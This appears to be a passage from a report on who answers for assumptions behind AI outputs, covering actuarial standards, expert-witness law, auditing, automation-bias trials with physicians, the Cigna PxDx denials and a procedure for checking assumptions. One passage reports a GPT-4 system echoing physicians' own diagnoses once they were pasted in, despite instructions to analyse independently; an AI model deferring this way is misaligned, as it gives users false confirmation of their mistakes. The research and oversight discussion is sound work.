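Actuaries estimate uncertain future costs, such as pensions and insurance claims. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41* (2010), or ASOP 41, covers how US actuaries communicate their findings. Under ASOP 41, an actuary's report should identify who is responsible for each material assumption. If it does not, the actuary who issued the report is responsible for the assumption. This is probably the most useful of these rules for conditional outputs, because someone is responsible for every material assumption even if the report names no one.

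The actuary must disclose when somebody else's assumption conflicts significantly with what she considers reasonable. She must also disclose if she was not qualified to judge the assumption, or could not have judged it without substantial extra work. Otherwise she need not disclose anything, but she then answers for the assumption under the rule on silence.

To disclaim responsibility for an assumption, an actuary names the assumption, who set it and why that party set it. She then explains either that it conflicts with her judgement or that she could not judge it. Unlike a tax adviser, she may therefore use an assumption that she considers unreasonable, as long as she tells the reader. This can be legitimate, for example when a pension trustee wants to see the effect of an optimistic investment return. The actuary can calculate that effect without endorsing the assumption.

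The ABCD, which investigates complaints against US actuaries, warns that they cannot avoid responsibility for something material by saying they relied on somebody else. They have to review it for reasonableness and consistency. The warning is compatible with ASOP 41 if an actuary who lacks the knowledge to judge an assumption checks what she can and says what she could not check.

The board is revising ASOP 41, and a draft was open for comment until June 2026. American Academy of Actuaries' *Comments on Third Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 41* (2026) quotes the proposed wording, which keeps the rule on silence. Three of the academy's committees asked for the wording to allow more clearly for divided work. In their example, a company values the medical benefits it has promised to retired employees. A healthcare actuary may take responsibility for the assumptions about medical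 costs, and a retirement actuary for the other assumptions and the final result. Without clearer wording, a reader might think that both had vouched for everything if each signs the whole report.

The Actuarial Standards Board's standard on models, *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, took effect in October 2020. It defines a model broadly enough to include spreadsheets and most AI systems. An actuary who presents a model's results should understand its basic operation, its important dependencies, and the inputs it is most sensitive to. She should also test it, for example by changing key assumptions, comparing its output with past results, or running it on data its developers set aside.

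An actuary who has limited ability to understand a model built by someone else must disclose how far she relied on it. She should also make a reasonable attempt to learn its intended purpose, how it generally works, what its results depend on, and its main strengths and weaknesses. This standard is realistic for AI models because it doesn't require her to explain every calculation. But "reasonable attempt" is vague, and an actuary could satisfy it by reading the vendor's brochure if nobody insisted on more.

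ASOP 56 also defines an assumption more narrowly than a reviewer needs, including only explicit inputs to a model, such as an interest rate or a default rate. If the AI model were trained only on patents that companies had licensed, its output would depend on the unstated premise that this patent will also find a licensee. The actuary would have to look for that premise among the model's limitations, because it would not appear on a list of inputs.

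In the hypothetical, the actuary must estimate what the insurer will lose if the borrower defaults on the $10 million loan. If the patent is worth $12.3 million, as the model forecasts, selling it would repay the loan in full. If it is worth $4.9 million, the correct figure, the insurer must pay the remaining $5.1 million. With a 10% chance of default, the expected loss is $510,000 rather than zero, so an insurer that relies on the model might charge far too little.

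The actuary could disclaim responsibility for the royalty forecast if she could not judge it without substantial extra work. She would have to name the party who set it. An AI model is not a party, so she could name the underwriter who chose the model or the vendor that supplied it. The disclaimer could therefore leave the insurer with a named party who had never agreed to answer for the forecast.

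### When an expert's assumed facts are not proved

Expert witnesses often base their opinions on facts that the court has not yet decided. In *The Ikarian Reefer* (1993), an English judge held that experts should state the facts or assumptions behind their opinions and consider any facts that might weaken those opinions. The party that called the expert can then try to prove the assumed facts with other evidence, and the opponent knows which facts to dispute.

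Justice Heydon, an Australian judge, set out the rule in more detail in *Makita v Sprowles* (2001). A woman had slipped on stairs at her employer's premises, and a physicist testified that the stairs were slippery. The New South Wales Court of Appeal overturned the judgment in her favour, partly because the physicist had not adequately explained how he reached his conclusion. Heydon wrote that experts must identify and prove the facts they observed themselves, and must also identify the facts they assumed, which someone has to prove in another way.

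*Dasreef v Hawchar* (2011) concerned a stonemason who became ill after breathing silica dust. An expert estimated that the dust cloud around a worker cutting stone would contain a thousand or more times the permitted level. He had never measured the dust from such work and had only once seen anyone use a grinder in that way. Australia's High Court held that the estimate was inadmissible as proof of how much dust the man had breathed, because the expert had not shown that it was based on his specialised knowledge. The stonemason still won, because other evidence supported his claim.

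The majority in *Dasreef* did not decide whether a court must exclude an expert's opinion whenever its assumed facts remain unproved. This may make little practical difference to the party that called the expert, because even if the court admits an opinion about what follows from a certain level of dust, that opinion carries little weight without proof of the level.

US federal courts are more flexible about the form of the evidence. Experts may rely on inadmissible facts if others in their field would reasonably rely on facts of that kind. For example, an appraiser may use sales figures that a colleague gave her by telephone. The party that calls her must still persuade the judge that she had sufficient facts and used a reliable method.

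The expert in the hypothetical could write, "I have been instructed to assume that the patent would have earned $2 million a year." It would then be proper for her to calculate damages from that figure even if she doubted it, and her client would have to prove the figure. If the court found that the patent would have earned only $0.8 million a year, her calculation would not support the damages claimed. She would have done nothing wrong, and her client would bear the loss.

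If the economist instead adopts the forecast as her own opinion, she must show that it came from her expertise. She cannot do that by describing her degrees if the number came from a model she doesn't understand. Her client may also be able to sue her for negligence, as clients in England have been able to do since *Jones v Kaney* (2011).

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a trust, a witness had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to cross-check his calculation of damages. He could not remember what he had asked it, which sources it had used or how it worked. The judge put one investment calculation to Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different answers, and the witness could not have explained even a large difference.

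### Can a model take the place of a human specialist?

These professions let advisers rely on specialists partly because specialists can answer questions. If an auditor asks a patent valuer why they forecast $2 million in royalties, the valuer may admit that half of that amount depends on one customer. An AI model can also generate an explanation, but, as with the clinical trial matchers, its explanation may not reflect how it produced the forecast. An adviser therefore learns more by changing the model's inputs than by asking it for an explanation.

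Valuers also have reputations to protect, since one who overvalued patents for years might find it hard to get work. With a model, only the vendor has this reason to be careful. But reputation is only an indirect sign of accuracy, and a model's accuracy may be easier to measure. An auditor could run a model on 500 older patents with known royalties, while a human valuer might need years to value that many. For the test to be fair, the patents must be similar to the one in question and absent from the model's training data. The auditor would also have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

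The risks to objectivity also differ when a model does the valuation. The model has no financial stake in the company, but the people using it may own shares or hope to be hired again. A manager could run it 20 times with slightly different descriptions of the patent and give the auditor only the highest result. With human valuers, the manager would have to consult several or find a dishonest one. Auditors should therefore ask for every run and its inputs, which the company can easily save.

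Finally, a specialist can owe duties to the people who rely on the work. A valuer may be liable for negligence, carry insurance and belong to a professional body that can expel her. If an auditor relies on a careless valuation, the valuer or her insurer may have to pay for some of the loss. A model cannot owe a duty, and a vendor's contract may limit what the vendor has to pay. An adviser who relies on a model may therefore bear a loss that she could have shared with a human specialist.

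The comparison with specialists is therefore weak where it depends on credentials, character or professional duty, and stronger where the adviser can test the work itself. For AI models, ASOP 56 and the audit rules on estimates are a better guide than the rules on choosing an expert, because they direct the adviser to examine data, assumptions and results. An adviser who cannot examine these has little reason to rely on a model, even if it performs well for others.

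Recent changes to the rules on experts do not remove this difficulty. In January 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board amended ISA 620, which it issues, to match new ethical rules on external experts. Those rules provide a framework for evaluating an expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity (IAASB, 2026). The amended standard still defines an auditor's expert as an individual or organisation.

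In June 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits, together with a review of the six largest audit firms. The review found that the firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality. Without such monitoring, a firm can't know whether its auditors catch a model's mistakes or simply approve its output.

Courts have been more restrictive with experts. Since February 2025, experts in the Supreme Court of New South Wales have needed the court's permission to use generative AI to prepare the content of a report. The requirement may keep invented text out of reports, but it does not help a judge decide whether a forecast is true when the expert was told to assume it.

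In January 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota excluded the declaration of Jeff Hancock, despite his expertise as a Stanford professor who studies AI and misinformation. He had used GPT-4o while drafting it, and it cited articles that did not exist. The error was one of fidelity, as in the cases about lawyers' briefs.

A draft US rule would have applied more directly to conditional outputs. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for comment. The draft would have required a party offering a machine's output without an expert to meet the same reliability test as expert testimony, including sufficient facts and reliable methods. A proof certificate might have helped show that the method was reliable, but the party would still have needed evidence for the royalty forecast.

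### Responsibility for the royalty forecast

The table applies the rules to the AI forecast of $2 million a year. It covers each adviser's professional duties, and a contract may add other duties.

| Adviser | May the adviser rely on the forecast? | What must the adviser test? | What must the adviser disclose? | Who answers if the forecast is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer giving an opinion on the shares | Not by assuming that the patent is worth $10 million; she may rely on officers' factual statements if she has no reason to doubt them | Whether the board properly judged the patent's value, and any sign that the officers are wrong | Any important assumption that readers would not expect | The lawyer, if her reliance was unreasonable; otherwise the officers or directors, if they were at fault |
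| Tax adviser | Yes, if the forecast is a reasonable assumption | The facts behind it, with reasonable effort, and anything inconsistent with it | Nothing expressly under section 10.37; her assumptions, if the company files the opinion for a public offering | The company for the missing tax; the adviser, if she used the forecast unreasonably |
| Auditor | Only after evaluating it | The forecast alone and together with other significant assumptions | No disclosure would reduce her responsibility | The auditor for the audit opinion; the company for its accounts |
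| Actuary | Yes | Whether it is reasonable, as far as she is qualified to judge, and how the model broadly works | How far she relied on the model; to disclaim the forecast, also who set it, why, and whether she disagreed or could not judge | The actuary, unless she properly disclaimed responsibility |
| Expert witness | Yes, as a stated assumption | Nothing beyond her own analysis, unless she adopts the forecast as her opinion | That she assumed the forecast, and any facts that weaken her opinion | The client, which fails to prove its damages; the expert may answer to the client if she carelessly adopted the forecast |

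## Does human review catch wrong AI outputs and wrong assumptions?

Human reviewers catch some wrong AI outputs, but in experiments they also accept many errors they would have avoided on their own. The professional rules on signing and reliance nevertheless depend on a competent person noticing when something is wrong. In most of the experiments, reviewers see a wrong conclusion about a case whose facts are all true. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how well reviewers catch a false fact from which a sound conclusion has been drawn, and a reviewer may be unable to detect such a fact from the papers in front of her.

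### Physicians who received deliberately wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial to measure automation bias among physicians who use ChatGPT. The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

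Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3% and the other group 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with flawed advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

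These averages include the three cases in which both groups were offered sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen an error. The effect on those who did may have been larger.

The trial's comparison group had correct advice, so the trial doesn't show that flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes some evidence for that from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy to well below its level without AI, while correct advice greatly improved it.

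A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with 72 AI-trained physicians. They worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light showing an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit may be large or very small.

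The traffic light can warn a physician only if the other models can detect the problem. If a written case gave a patient's weight as 85 kg instead of 58, all the models would calculate from 85 and the light would probably be green. Models can also agree on a wrong answer when the input is correct. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic, using eight different set-ups. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups chose the same topic, but human coders had chosen another. Models from different families may share fewer errors than eight set-ups of one model, but their agreement still doesn't prove that an answer is correct.

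### Experience and explanations

Radiologists showed the same weakness before language models were common. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

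*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the AI suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 breast imaging residents, also found that training level gave marked protection, though its sample was very small. Neither experiment can show how often radiologists accept errors in practice, because a real product may be wrong much less often and give its users different reasons to trust it.

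Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. They showed 457 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure, with diagnoses from a model that made systematic mistakes, such as favouring pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. *From model failure to system harm* reports that the biased model reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw explanations marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, but these explanations did not significantly protect them.

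An explanation can only help a reviewer who recognises when it is bad, and recognising this may take as much work as solving the original problem. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task without it. Checking the arithmetic in a dosing program easily meets that condition, but checking a contested reading of a patent claim may not, because the lawyer has to interpret the patent herself.

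### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

Many AI tools now cite sources so that users can check their answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how this affects physicians. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks, answers a question and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. The researchers did not plant any errors, so CORA's wrong answers were its own mistakes.

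Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their decisions depended heavily on whether they thought a source supported CORA.

| Situation | What the physician should do | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right | Adopt CORA's answer | 93 of 121 did (76.9%) | 17 of 50 did (34.0%) |
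| Physician right at first, CORA wrong | Keep the original answer | 8 of 23 did (34.8%) | 23 of 25 did (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong but a source seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians often mistook a passage about the right disease or drug for evidence that CORA's answer was correct. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) report in *Research with AI Agents* that even when current models search the web, roughly a quarter to a half of their citations name a real source on the right topic that doesn't support the claim.

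The 34.8% figure is imprecise because it comes from 23 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%. The researchers also didn't control which sources seemed supportive. Physicians may have found the sources more convincing on hard questions, where they were already unsure of their own answers, which could explain part of the difference. An experiment that presented the same wrong answer with good citations, irrelevant citations or none would show how much the citations themselves contribute.

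Reviewers can also be too sceptical. The physicians in this study failed to adopt a correct answer from CORA in 61 cases where their own was wrong, more often than they gave in to a wrong one. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found the opposite with a different system, as physicians trusted an incorrect output in 49 cases and distrusted a correct one in five. If a hospital only told its staff to be more suspicious of AI, they could therefore miss as many good corrections as they avoided bad ones.

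### Does it help to decide before seeing the AI's answer?

A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. The physicians who used CORA all recorded an answer first, but many still gave up a correct one. Mock jurors viewed a radiologist more favorably if the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists either see the AI's advice from the start or record a provisional decision first. Those who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so deciding first did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

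A larger trial found no clear difference in diagnostic reasoning scores between physicians who saw an AI's opinion before forming their own and those who saw it afterwards. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to one of these orders, using a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85% and the others 82%, an adjusted difference of 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

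This result does not show that reading the AI first is safer. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored about as well as or better than either group, so physicians who deferred to it would usually have improved their scores. An AI that made more mistakes might have reversed the result. Even with this AI, physicians who consulted it second lost points on their final diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases, though they gained points in 36%.

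Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's answers tended to follow the physicians'. In the AI-second group, physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently first, but in 48% of a sample of 29 cases, the list from that analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses. This happened in only 3% of cases when the AI had not been given the physician's answers. A physician who wants a second opinion should therefore write down her view but keep it from the model until the model has answered, because the model may otherwise repeat her mistake and appear to confirm it.

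Other researchers have tried to make people think harder when making a decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes measures such as checklists, pauses and requiring a doctor to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first. It also discusses an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. Participants found the most effective measures frustrating, and busy professionals may learn to click through them.

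Forced reflection doesn't always work, even in an experiment. *AI Watchdog* reports that three such measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The measures failed most clearly among people who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably among those who most need a prompt. The task may explain the difference, since people asked why an answer might be wrong can often find the flaw if it is an answer to a puzzle, but may produce only a general doubt if it is a prediction of a patient's behaviour.

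### What makes a review independent

A review is independent only if the reviewer can form her own view, see the material behind the output, take enough time, understand the subject, and refuse to sign. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent work on human oversight that sets similar conditions, under which a clinician must not only be present but also have knowledge, room to think, authority and a real opportunity to intervene.

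Organisations often omit the first condition, independence. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving medicines in an Australian children's hospital, where policy required a second nurse to check certain doses. A check was independent only if the second nurse was not told what the first had found. Of more than 3,500 doses that required a double check, about 1% received an independent one. In almost all the others, the first nurse shared information that could lead the second to the same answer, so the check could not reliably catch a mistake in the first nurse's reasoning.

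The FDA's independent-review criterion for clinical software is also meant to give reviewers access to the source material. The CORA experiment suggests that showing a reviewer a passage may not be enough if the reviewer cannot see what the passage leaves out. To check an AI's reading of a disputed claim term, a patent attorney needs the whole patent and its prosecution history, because the sentence that shows the reading is wrong may be in a paragraph the AI did not quote.

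The time a reviewer needs depends on how many outputs she has to check. Yorke tested a rule that sent an output for human review if the model's score fell below 0.99. With the same model, questions and threshold, the share sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across eight set-ups. For 1,200 outputs, that is about 11 to 492 reviews. An office with a single reviewer might rush through 492. Average accuracy was nearly the same in every set-up, but the office might take the lower number as a sign of quality.

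Competence includes being able to do the task without the tool. Lotz and Wenzel argue that people who have never designed an analysis themselves cannot judge whether an AI agent has done one correctly, and that only those who can check can bear responsibility. This is plausible as an account of moral responsibility, because people have little control over errors they cannot recognise, but it does not describe the law. Two of the lawyers in the Kansas cursor case paid fines for a brief they had not read, and lacking the skill to check it would not have been a defence.

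Authority is the hardest condition for outsiders to see. The associate in the same case had a law degree and access to a legal database, but his superiors had asked him only to tidy a senior lawyer's draft. A hospital could have a similar problem if it lets doctors reject an AI recommendation but questions every rejection and no acceptances. To find out whether reviewers can refuse in practice, a manager might look at how often they do and what happens to them afterwards.

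### Cigna's doctors and 1.2 seconds for each claim

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the US health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to compare the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the pair was not on Cigna's list of acceptable combinations, the system marked the claim for denial and a Cigna doctor signed the denial. ProPublica reported that doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

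The doctors may well have been competent and free to refuse, but nobody can read a medical history in 1.2 seconds. At that speed, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. Five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of more than 70 people for those two months.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx used simple code matching rather than AI, covered a limited group of low-cost tests and procedures, and helped it pay doctors faster. It also said that the review happened after treatment, so nobody was refused care. Reviewing claims after treatment does limit the harm, though patients could still receive an unexpected bill. But either matching codes needs no medical judgement, in which case the doctor's signature added nothing to the decision, or it does and the doctors had no time to exercise it.

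A denial from PxDx is a conditional output, whether or not the software counts as AI, because it is right only if the diagnosis code gives the whole reason for the test. Suppose a doctor orders a vitamin D test because a patient has bone pain and takes a drug that lowers vitamin D, but the doctor's office enters only the code for tiredness. The system can match the codes correctly and still deny a test that the patient needed. The patient's file mentions the bone pain and the drug, but the reviewing doctor did not open it.

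Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that it had not given their claims the medical review it owed them. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and allowed part to proceed. The judge was deciding whether the allegations could support a claim, not whether they were true or whether the denials were unlawful.

California's rules became more specific in January 2025, when a state law began requiring a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to make decisions about medical necessity when a health insurer uses AI or similar software, and to consider the patient's clinical history and circumstances. This is better than requiring only a signature, because a regulator can ask whether the doctor opened the history. The doctor could still open it for only two seconds, so a regulator would also want to see how long doctors spent and what share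 of proposed denials they overturned.

### Evidence from legal and patent work

There is much less evidence about lawyers than about doctors. Court decisions on invented cases cannot show what share of AI errors lawyers detect, because nobody counts the errors lawyers catch before filing.

Studies of legal AI tools measure how often the tools make errors, not how often lawyers catch them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) found that leading commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions.

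In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues gave law students realistic tasks to complete with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal tool that retrieves sources, or without AI. Students who used o1-preview handed in more invented material than those who worked without AI, while students who used the legal tool handed in about the same amount as those without AI. The students therefore missed some errors, but the experiment doesn't show what share they caught, because the researchers counted only the errors left in the finished work. Practising lawyers might catch more errors, or they might be in more of a hurry and catch fewer.

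For patents, the most relevant research concerns searches for earlier inventions. Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020), in *Machine learning and human capital complementarities*, examined what happens when a patent application gives a search tool incomplete information. For example, an applicant may describe a familiar device in unusual words, which makes earlier versions harder to find. The machine-learning tool was biased toward documents whose wording resembled the claims, and people needed knowledge of the field to find the most relevant ones. The tool worked as designed, but its input was incomplete. A reviewer who only checked the tool's results would not know what was missing, while an engineer who knew the device's usual name could search for it.

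### How far the experiments apply to wrong inputs

Almost all the medical trials used written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* makes the same observation about randomised research on language models in diagnosis. In a written case, the facts are true by definition. When Qazi and colleagues inserted a wrong diagnosis, a physician could compare it with symptoms and test results that pointed to a different one. But when an input is false, the record may point to the wrong answer.

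To show the difference, the table compares the invented 425 mg dose with other errors a dosing program could make for the same patient, who weighs 58 kg and should receive 290 mg.

| What goes wrong | Would a prescriber find it by working out the dose from the chart herself? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The chart gives 58 kg, but the program recommends 425 mg | Yes | Repeating the calculation |
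| The program misreads the chart's 58 kg as 85 | Yes, if she reads the chart correctly | Comparing the input with the chart |
| The chart itself gives 85 kg | No, she would also get 425 mg | The scales, the patient or an older record |
| The program presumes normal kidneys, and the chart has no kidney test | Only if she notices that the test is missing | A blood test |

A prescriber who forms her view before seeing the program's output does not depend on the program, but she still depends on the weight the nurse recorded. Forming a view first and being required to reflect are therefore least likely to help when the record is wrong, unless reflection leads her to check another source.

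The closest experiment on this point involved no AI. Douglass and colleagues (2018) had 43 pairs of hospital nurses care for a simulated patient and introduced a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. In the single-check group, 9% detected the error, compared with 33% in the double-check group. The small sample leaves the size of the benefit very uncertain. Even with two nurses checking, most missed the error, although they could have found it by calculating the dose.

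Experiments on wrong conclusions support a modest claim about wrong inputs. If physicians often accept a diagnosis that the facts on the page contradict, they probably do not routinely discover false facts that nothing on the page contradicts. But the effect cannot be assumed to be the same size for wrong inputs. Some are easier to notice than a subtle misdiagnosis, such as a weight of 850 kg, or 85 kg for a visibly slight patient. Others leave no trace, so even the most careful reviewer would miss them.

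False inputs may also become more common as AI writes more of the record. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, combined earlier studies and found that documentation improved when clinicians worked with language models, but about 26% to 36% of it still contained factual errors. They consider the evidence preliminary. If a later program uses a note containing such an error, a reviewer who compares the program's answer with the note will find that they agree, so the comparison won't reveal the error.

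A hospital could test whether its reviewers catch false inputs by showing prescribers doses that a program had calculated correctly from simulated charts, some with a false weight. Half of the prescribers would also get an older record with the true weight. If that half caught many more errors, the hospital would know that its staff needed another source more than further training in scepticism. If both groups missed the errors, it would know that supplying the older record was not enough and that somebody had to make the prescribers look at it.

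## How can a reviewer inspect the assumptions?

A reviewer can inspect the assumptions behind a conditional output by listing them, identifying which would reverse the decision if false, and checking those against a source the system did not use. Researchers have tested a few parts of the procedure below, but nobody appears to have tested all of it in a law firm or hospital.

1. List everything the output depends on, including defaults that nobody stated.
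2. Sort the items into facts that somebody can check now, professional judgements, and things nobody can know yet.
3. Change each item and see whether the conclusion reverses.
4. For the items that matter, look for evidence from outside the system.
5. Record who accepted each item, on what basis and until when.
6. Tell the client or patient which important items remain open.

In a hypothetical case, a company rents offices for $200,000 a year under a lease that runs until 30 September 2032. It may leave five years early, on 30 September 2027, if it gives the landlord six months' notice and has paid all its rent by that date. In November 2026 its lawyer asks an AI tool whether notice given on 15 January 2027 would end the lease. A language model extracts the dates from a scanned copy, a proof checker confirms the calculation, and the tool answers yes. If that answer is wrong, the company could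 owe another $1 million in rent.

### Listing what the output depends on

Implicit assumptions are the hardest to list. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) studies them in code written by language models. Wu defines an implicit assumption as a choice that the code follows but the request did not mention, when a different choice would also have satisfied the request. For example, a model asked for a login system may protect the passwords with MD5, an outdated method. The code would pass its tests but leave the passwords exposed. Wu's benchmark contains 180 programs of about 11 lines each, with an average of 3.8 implicit assumptions per program.

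Software can draft the list but can't complete it. When the extraction tool had to identify the specific choice, not just its general type, the best combination of open models scored 0.66 out of 1 on F1, the measure used to test VERDICT. The tool sometimes listed security features that the code did not have. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, and developers checked them for only 30 of the programs, so the score partly measures agreement with GPT-4o.

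Missing information is especially easy to overlook. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. Seven errors escaped every reviewer, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting something from the paper. A reviewer should therefore start from what the decision requires rather than what the output contains. The tool's answer about the lease does not mention unpaid rent because the language model extracted only dates. The lawyer would find the payment condition by reading the clause and asking what must be true for the company to leave.

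Translating the checked statement back into plain language also helps, and *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) recommends it for AI-produced research. For the lease, the result would be "15 January 2027 is at least six months before 30 September 2027", which is true but is not what the lawyer asked.

Eigner and colleagues also warn about default values. In Lean, the greatest lower bound of an empty set of real numbers is 0, although no such bound exists in ordinary mathematics. A clinical program with a similar default might give a patient's highest recorded blood pressure as 0 when nobody had measured it, and so classify the patient as below the limit.

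People lose track of assumptions as they accumulate. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), researchers watched people analyse data with a chatbot and found that they struggled to find and correct its earlier assumptions. The researchers then built two systems that display each assumption separately and let users edit it. The 18 people who tried them felt more in control, but this does not show that they caught more errors.

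### Sorting the list and changing each item

Each kind of item needs different treatment. The lawyer can check today whether the same landlord still owns the building. She has to judge whether a disputed $3,000 repair charge counts as "rent" under the lease, and she can support that judgement with reasons but cannot look up the answer. Nobody can know yet whether the company will have paid everything by 30 September 2027, so somebody has to check nearer the time.

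The next step is to find the conditions that could change the answer. Notice given on 15 January would provide eight and a half months' warning. That would still be in time if the parties had amended the notice period to eight months, but not to nine. Whether "six months" means calendar months or 26 weeks makes no difference, so the lawyer need not spend time on it.

Changing one item at a time can miss combinations that change the result, as it could in Koomullil's search for decisive patent terms. Suppose notice counts from the day it arrives. Neither an eight-month notice period nor a letter that arrived three weeks late would cause a missed deadline alone, but together they would make the notice six days too late.

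Eigner and colleagues also suggest testing whether the system used an input by changing it and running the check again. If the result stays the same when it should change, the system did not use that input. The lawyer could tell the tool that the company owes $50,000 in rent. If the tool still answered that the lease would end, she would know that it had not applied the payment condition.

Changing one assumption may affect others. When Wu had GPT-4o revise one assumption and rewrite only the code that seemed to depend on it, about one program in six no longer compiled, mostly because the revision had broken code linked to another assumption. The lawyer faces a similar risk. If the landlord has sold the building, the notice may have to go to the new owner, and the company may also have been paying rent to the wrong account.

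Changing the plan is sometimes easier than settling an assumption. The lawyer could spend days researching whether a repair charge is rent, and a court might still disagree with her. If the company pays the $3,000 under protest and disputes it later, whether the charge is rent no longer affects the lease. Similarly, a prescriber who has no kidney test may be able to choose a drug that the kidneys do not clear.

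### Why another check may add little

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers miss different errors. Suppose each misses a fraction *p* of errors, and their misses have correlation *r*. The fraction that both miss is:

*p² + r·p(1 − p)*

The first term is the share of errors both reviewers would miss if their misses were unrelated, and the second is the extra overlap. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors, both miss 4% when *r* is 0, 12% when *r* is 0.5, and 20% when *r* is 1, in which case the second reviewer catches no errors that the first missed.

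A shared input raises *r* even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose one error in ten lies in a document that both rely on, where neither can detect it. Each reviewer also misses one in nine of the remaining errors, independently of the other. Each then misses 20% of all errors, and about 11% are missed by both, so *r* is about 0.44. Adding a hundred reviewers who work from the same document could not reduce the share of errors that everyone misses below 10%.

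An amendment missing from the scanned lease would be an error of this kind. A second AI tool and a senior partner could both read the scan carefully and agree that the notice period was six months. The company's previous lawyer, who keeps a separate file, might know that the amendment changed it.

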